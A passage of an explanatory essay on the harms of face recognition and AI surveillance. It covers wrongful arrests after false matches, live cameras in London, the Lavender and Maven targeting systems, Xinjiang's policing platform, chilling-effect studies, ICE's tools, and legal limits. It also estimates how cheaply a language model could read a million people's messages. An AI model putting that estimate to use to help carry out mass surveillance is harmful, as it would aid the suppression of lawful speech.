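5. Two days later a search of licence plate readers found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.
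6. After six months with no further investigation, the investigator applied for an arrest warrant. He cited the 93% match and the manager's identification. He left out the licence plates, the phone call, the word "regular" and the distance to Dillon's home.

A judge signed the warrant, and in August 2024 a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

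Police dispute that the software was the only reason for the arrest. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police say two witnesses picked out Dillon's photograph, while the complaint describes one. The Jacksonville sheriff said he would throw out any officer who brought him a face recognition match as grounds for an arrest.

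### Counting the wrongful arrests

The complaint counts 15 publicly known cases in the United States in which police arrested the wrong person after relying on a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine in March 2026. The ACLU had named 14 people by April, in Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Most of the people arrested in the known cases are Black.

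Alain Vizcay Osorio, who isn't on the ACLU's lists, was probably also wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. He was arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. In November a federal judge in Kentucky allowed him to sue a detective over the arrest, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported.

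| Person | Reason to doubt the match | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else | 10 days |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, 2021 | She had never been to Maryland, where the frauds took place | 6 months |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant and the carjacker wasn't | About 10 hours |
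| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | He lived 300 miles away and had a prominent scar | Overnight |
| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina | Time sheets put him at work in another state | Nearly 3 months |

Lawsuits over these errors don't always succeed. A judge dismissed Woodruff's in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail over a match made for police in Fargo, North Dakota, sued in September 2026, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

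Fifteen or sixteen known cases in more than seven years is a small number for a country the size of the United States. The true number is certainly higher, because police don't always disclose that they used face recognition, and people may learn about it years later or never. Kimberlee Williams's case became public almost five years after her arrest. Nobody has published the total number of searches or of correct arrests, so the error rate can't be calculated from these cases. They are better evidence of how police come to believe a false match.

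### How officers came to trust the match

In more than half of the 15 cases, police showed a witness a photo line-up and the witness chose the same person as the software. Officers took this as a second, independent identification. But the software had selected that person for resembling the culprit, while police had selected the other photos for resembling the suspect. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does.

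A witness's identification is weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would look like the culprit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search returns 11 candidates, one of them guilty, and police investigate one at random. The odds of guilt are 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9%. If a witness would pick a guilty suspect out of a line-up 80% of the time and an unremarkable innocent one 5% of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the chance of guilt to about 62%. But if the suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time even if innocent, an identification multiplies the odds by only 1.6 and raises the chance to about 14%, though the witness may be just as confident.

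A match can also gain credibility as people pass it on. A bank investigator in the Kimberlee Williams case sent a picture of the fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software. It told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as a woman already under investigation in the first county. Detectives compared the pictures by eye and thought the two women looked alike. They apparently never checked whether Williams had been in Maryland.

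The phrase "93% match" probably made things worse for Dillon, because it sounds like a 93% chance of guilt. The judge who signed the warrant could not have known that the same pair of faces might score 0.4 or 6,800 on another system.

### Live cameras in London

The Metropolitan Police uses live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and police made 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, went to prison for two years. The force plans to put cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes the force's commissioner,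 Mark Rowley, as saying that policing "will fail" if the police aren't allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals.

London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a facial recognition trial that cost £320,000. The system made one false match and did not directly lead to any arrests, as Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

The rail trial scanned half a million faces and produced one false alert. At the earlier example's rate of one per 1,000 people, it would have produced about 500, so a well-configured modern system can do far better than that example assumed. At the trial's rate, scanning 100,000 people would produce a false alert about one time in five. One false alert is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but critics who assume that live scanning must overwhelm police with false alerts are wrong.

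The rail trial also shows the limits of a low error rate. Even an excellent system will find few wanted people if few pass the cameras. The police may have missed some, since a strict threshold reduces false alerts but also lets more wanted people through, and nobody knows how many walked past.

A false alert in the street usually does less harm than a false match in a warrant application, because an officer can talk to the person and look at identification before deciding on an arrest. But that check can fail. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the wrongful arrest of a man after a match, and wants the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament passes a law on it. The arrest total for Croydon doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, because it leaves out people whom officers stopped and let go.

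Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. False matches led staff to confront customers, ban some of them and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found more false matches in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

### Choosing targets in war

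Mistakes are much more serious when a recognition system helps choose which people or buildings to bomb. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it used surveillance data to score people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that the number of targets depended on the cutoff score commanders chose.

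At one point Lavender had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that it was right about 90% of the time in a sample that was checked. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of these people were not militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in just over 200 hours.

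The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts include a human decision, so they disagree mostly about how thoroughly people reviewed each target. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected would largely settle this, but the army hasn't published them.

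The role of AI is even less clear in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's system for combining intelligence from many sources and helping staff select targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November.

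If the intelligence was out of date, better recognition might not have helped. A system can identify a building correctly and still pass on an old label that calls it a military site. Someone has to check recent pictures to see what the building is used for now. At 30 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 500 hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Staff may have checked many of the targets before the war, so the pace of the strikes alone doesn't prove that they skipped these checks.

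The Minab strike is also an uncertain example of harm by a narrow system, because Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, a general language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in it.

### Do thresholds and human review solve the problem?

Police forces and vendors reply that people make mistakes too. Witnesses misidentify strangers, and the complaint in Dillon's case itself states that professional face examiners have an average error rate of about 30% on simulated searches. A good algorithm may well compare two clear photographs more accurately than a person can. Police forces and vendors argue that a strict threshold and a trained reviewer will catch the remaining errors.

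The rail trial supports the claim about thresholds, at least for live cameras. But a threshold can't protect anyone if police ask for the most similar faces regardless of score. The people who set it may also face pressure to lower it, as commanders reportedly did when they wanted more targets from Lavender.

Human review has a weaker record, because people tend to defer to machines. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people doing a simulated flight task with a mostly reliable computer aid missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Experts defer to machines too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an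 AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%.

The case of Trevis Williams in New York shows how face recognition errors can cause harm even when police apparently follow their own rules. A human reviewer chose Williams from the search results and the victim picked him out of six photographs, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. The suspect was an Amazon delivery driver, but police didn't ask Amazon who had been working, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. The department disputes that face recognition has led it to make false arrests.

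Review works better when it uses evidence that the software did not help select, such as a work schedule, a phone's location or a fingerprint. Detroit, for example, no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. Such a rule would have helped Dillon only if the investigator had also been required to disclose evidence against the match, because the investigator had already ordered the licence plate search and left the result out of his warrant application.

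## How surveillance causes harm when it works as intended

Rules about thresholds and corroborating evidence can protect people like Robert Dillon, whom police mistook for somebody else, but not people whom a system identifies correctly and whom the authorities want to punish for lawful behaviour. In March 2017 a woman in Aksu, a prefecture in China's Xinjiang region, received four calls from a foreign number. A police computer system flagged her for "links to sensitive countries", and officials detained her. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) calls her Ms T. The system had recorded the calls accurately, including their length in seconds, and when Human Rights Watch rang the number, it reached her sister.

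Better accuracy can make this kind of harm worse. If most alerts are false, as can happen when wanted people are rare, police spend most of their time on the wrong people, which limits how many wanted people they can pursue. A system that is nearly always right removes that limit.

Face recognition also makes watching people much cheaper. If following one person around the clock takes six officers, following 10,000 people takes 60,000. But once a city has cameras and good face-matching software, following one more person takes little more than adding a photograph to a list.

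### From collection to punishment

The most detailed public account of such a system is Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019). It describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. By credible estimates, the authorities were holding up to a million of them in political education camps. The platform works roughly like this:

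1. **Collect.** Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones record where people go. Officials visit homes and enter details such as a person's exact height and the colour of their car.
2. **Identify.** The authorities attach each record to a national identity number. Officials can use face recognition to check that a person matches their identity card.
3. **Link.** The number connects a person's phone, car, electricity use, parcels and relatives.
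4. **Flag.** The system picks out people who depart from what it treats as normal, perhaps by using too much electricity or a phone registered to someone else.
5. **Act.** An app sends an official to investigate. The authorities may then do nothing, restrict the person's movements or send them to a camp.

Little of this needs advanced AI. Much of the platform seemed to consist of simple "if a, then b" rules. For example, if the driver of a car isn't its registered owner, the app prompts an official to investigate. Face recognition helps mostly with the second step, but knowing whose record they are looking at makes the other steps far more useful to the police.

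### What the Xinjiang evidence shows

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officials' app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. They examined the source code and rebuilt dozens of the app's screens, which a person familiar with the app recognised. The app treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. It also prompted officials to look out for people "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door".

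The researchers had no password, so they never saw the app filled with real data, and they learned little about how the central system behind it worked. The app is therefore good evidence of what officials were told to look for, but not of how often they found it or what they did next.

A leaked spreadsheet fills part of this gap by naming more than 2,000 people from Aksu whom officials detained between 2016 and 2018, often with a reason. Human Rights Watch checked the list partly by showing it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 close relatives. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of taking part in or plotting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because they were related to somebody else under suspicion. The list covers only detained people from one part of one prefecture, so it can't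 show what share of those flagged the authorities left alone.

Surveillance in Xinjiang took many officials, not just a small group watching a large one. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, or about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims. The work wore them out. One official told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues could never have finished their checks if they had done them seriously. They asked leading questions, such as whether a missing villager had just been working in the fields, and recorded that everything was fine. He wasn't sure "whether it is our conscience or that we are tired". Tired officials are a poor safeguard for residents, but a system that needs fewer officials would remove even this protection.

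### Face recognition and unrest in China

To find out whether such technology reduces unrest, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined 9,267 reports of political unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with data on about three million government purchasing contracts. They picked out 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make face recognition systems.

Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were responding to it.

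It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places that expect trouble buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police can't control:

1. They predicted local unrest from weather such as thunder and rain, and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.
2. They checked how much unrest actually followed when the weather favoured it.
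3. They compared prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of face recognition with those whose police had bought little.

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation change towards favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. Police AI combined with more cameras cut the effect of the weather by about half, though cameras without AI did little. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because prefectures with more police AI were richer or better run.

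The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis the data are almost consistent with no effect. Police AI also wasn't distributed at random, so some other difference between police forces could explain part of the result. The data on unrest come from news reports, and only about a quarter of these describe protests. The rest describe public demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott. If police with more AI also kept more unrest out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. Beraja and colleagues think this unlikely, because China's censors generally haven't targeted local unrest and the three types of event gave similar results. They also say that China's political stability doesn't depend mainly on AI.

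The study also supports the worry about cheap control. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new staff had desk jobs. The companies that won these contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. One government's purchases may therefore make the same tools easier for others to buy.

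### Whether people who feel watched go quiet

A government may not need to arrest many people if the rest censor themselves. Researchers call this self-censorship a chilling effect. They had a chance to measure it after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting communications data on a huge scale.

In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Jonathon Penney recalls a study he did as a doctoral student at Oxford, which compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects before and after the revelations. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* reports that traffic to articles on terrorism-related topics fell by almost 30%. The data cover more than 81 million page views, but they come from one website around one event. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may also have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, in which case part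 of the fall was a return to normal.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in 41 countries over the same period and found that people searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the US government. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker adds that people in America's main trading partners also searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder". The statistics blog StatsChat (2014) cautioned that the American drop was small and that other categories of search fell too. Some of the decline may therefore be unrelated to fear of the NSA.

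Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who is reminded of surveillance. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 827 Swiss internet users received 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt included a news article on a sensitive subject, and each article had a 70% chance of being a version that also drew attention to data collection. For example, one article described a new abortion ban, and the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban.

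After reading the surveillance versions of the articles, people felt slightly less comfortable sharing an opinion, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of being comfortable searching for more information fell by 13%. If 60% would otherwise have been comfortable, that drop would leave about 57%. These versions only slightly increased the sense of being watched, since most participants already felt watched, so the experiment may understate the effect of surveillance itself. It also mostly measured how comfortable people said they were, not what they did in ordinary life. People who happened to receive more of the surveillance articles weren't reliably less comfortable overall, so there is little sign that the effect builds up.

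Saying the wrong thing is seldom dangerous in Switzerland, which has strong privacy laws, but it can be in Kazakhstan, where the government has repeatedly intercepted internet traffic and security forces killed protesters in January 2022. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Reminding participants that the government could see online activity made them about three percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions. The drop was 4.2 points for the question on domestic politics, which was whether protest is generally justified. The effect was 6.1 points among people who follow foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else. Promising that encryption would protect their answers made no detectable difference.

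The three-point effect is small, but the experiment measured only how one more reminder affected people who already live under surveillance. The sample also leaves out anyone too frightened to take a political survey, and declining to answer a question is different from staying away from a demonstration. People don't always respond to surveillance by withdrawing. Festic and colleagues cite a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong that found no direct effect of the national security law on political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they managed their privacy more carefully and were more politically active.

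Together, these studies are good evidence that reminders of surveillance make some people a little more cautious, but much weaker evidence about how twenty years of surveillance changes a society, because a six-week experiment can't measure that.

### Immigration officers in the United States

Democracies are building some of the same links. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (July 2025) reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using face recognition designed for the border to identify migrants, activists and protesters on American streets.

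A year later, the agency was planning to share the technology. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that potentially more than a thousand agencies would get an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (Raw Story, 2026) put the number at over 1,200 local police departments in 32 states, which would be able to search a federal database of 250 million entries. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some departments were already able to use the app by 19 June.

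ICE is also working on the later steps. In September, *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* (Kimery, 2026) described a plan to spend more than $100 million on a network of analysts connecting field offices with the national centres that process identity queries. In October, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the agency was linking data across its divisions and using 12 AI applications.

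In late 2022 David Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked Americans about an imaginary government platform that combined face recognition, video and official databases to find people who broke the law. They told some respondents that it could also identify people at an unauthorised protest. In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, Karpa argues that ICE has made the scenario real, because its officers scan faces in the field and draw on health records.

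The comparison with Xinjiang is limited because ICE has a legal duty to enforce immigration law, and American courts and newspapers can challenge what it does. Cox's report, for instance, relied on freedom-of-information law. These accounts also describe plans, contracts and tools more than results. Judging the harm would require knowing how many people officers scanned, how many were citizens or protesters, and what happened to them. The concern is that officers can use the same app to check immigration status as easily at a demonstration as at a traffic stop.

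### Reading a million people's messages

Recognition systems can show where someone went and whom they met, but working out what people think used to require staff. A general language model can now read messages, transcripts and reports in many languages, and models that accept images can describe what happens in a video.

Suppose a government collects 2,000 words a day from each of a million people. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need eight minutes to read each person's words. Reading everything would take about 133,000 hours a day, or 16,700 eight-hour shifts, and would cost $2 million a day at $15 an hour.

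A model processes 2,000 English words as about 2,700 tokens, so a million people produce 2.7 billion tokens a day. Prices vary a lot, but OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 when it released the model in 2025. At that price, the reading would cost about $3,300 a day, roughly a six-hundredth of the human cost, or $1.20 per person per year. A small city could afford even ten times that. Brief written summaries would add to the bill, but not enough to make it unaffordable.

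Video is more expensive to process, but the shortage of people to watch it is also greater. Human Rights Watch cites a market estimate that China had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2016. If each viewer watched ten screens, watching all of them around the clock would take about 53 million shifts a day. Most footage is therefore watched only if something happens, and software that can search it makes old recordings useful.

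A language model can also look for things that nobody wrote a rule about. The Xinjiang app could flag WhatsApp because it was on a list, but a model could be asked to find everyone who seems bitter about a local official, including people who use sarcasm or nicknames. It would make mistakes, but a government that mainly wants people to be afraid may not mind much. A model can also keep questioning people without tiring, unlike the official who accepted any excuse about working in the fields.

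This sum shows that such reading is affordable, not that a particular government does it. The government must also obtain the messages, which encryption can prevent, and someone has to act on the results. If the model flagged one person in a thousand each day and each case took half an hour, the follow-up would need about 63 shifts, compared with 16,700 for the reading.

### What the law forbids

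The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal limits. Since February 2025 it has banned building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or security cameras. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling, and some kinds of social scoring. Police may not use live face recognition to identify people at a distance in public places, with exceptions for:

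- finding victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- locating suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country that wants to use these exceptions must pass its own law. A court or independent authority must also approve each use, although in urgent cases police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

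The Act has large gaps. It doesn't ban searches of recorded footage but classes them as high-risk and requires safeguards, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so much of the Xinjiang platform, with its "if a, then b" instructions, might not count as AI under European law. In that case, data protection law would have to cover it.

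In the United States, the AI supplier Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to military systems. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different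 law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that a company's terms of service are an odd place to settle what the state may do to its citizens, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But this argument supports a law against mass surveillance rather than having no limit. A supplier's refusal is also a weak protection, because a government can buy from a competitor or download a model with public weights. And the assurances Anthropic wanted covered only Americans.

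### Finding people, and blaming institutions

The same systems can find people whom almost everyone wants found, such as the sex offender whom London police arrested during the Croydon pilot. A camera network that can follow a dissident across a city can also follow a kidnapped child, for whom an hour may matter a great deal. Supporters add that the software can check faces against a short list and immediately delete the data of anyone not on it, so finding one person doesn't require keeping records on everyone else.

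That safeguard is real, but it depends on settings that the operator can change. The operator could replace a list of missing children with a list of protesters. In Xinjiang, officials came to use the platform's data for much more than security. Human Rights Watch found that they used it to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to select workers for factory transfer schemes.

Some people conclude that institutions cause the harm and technology is only a tool, and much of the evidence from Xinjiang supports them. The rules were crude, the courts took no part, and the official Human Rights Watch interviewed said that arrest quotas led his colleagues to detain drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Neither improvements nor faults in the software explain those detentions. Institutions also matter in democracies, where privacy laws, independent courts and a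 free press help to expose and check abuses of surveillance, according to a footnote in the 2019 study.

But the *AI-tocracy* results are hard to explain if technology makes no difference. All the prefectures were under the same ruling party, yet weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police had more face recognition. Technology also changes the institutions that use it, because a police force that needs fewer patrol officers has fewer people who might refuse an order, leak a list or pretend that a villager was in the fields. Institutions largely decide whom the state watches, while technology affects how many people it can watch and how many others must cooperate. Databases can also outlast the government that built them, so records collected by a careful government may later be used by a careless one.

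### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Critics often say that warnings about superhuman AI distract from harms like these. An essay in Undark discusses why the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to focus on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. It suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat is much easier for them than dealing with present harms.

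Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used online survey experiments to test the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They randomly assigned people to read different kinds of headline about AI, including predictions of catastrophe, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. People who read about catastrophe did not become less concerned about present problems, and the University of Zurich reports that they remained aware of present threats. The 10,800 participants consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses, according to a summary by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

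This is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and each new fear uses some of it up. It is weaker evidence about surveillance, which isn't among the examples in Hoes's summary. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

The experiments also don't test whether legislators, journalists and funders get distracted. Their time is limited, and a committee that spends its morning on superintelligence can't spend it on face recognition. Researchers could compare how often lawmakers took up police surveillance before and after well-publicised warnings about AGI. Undark's suspicion about motives may fit some companies, but Anthropic, which warns about catastrophic AI more than most, went to court in a dispute that began partly over present-day surveillance.
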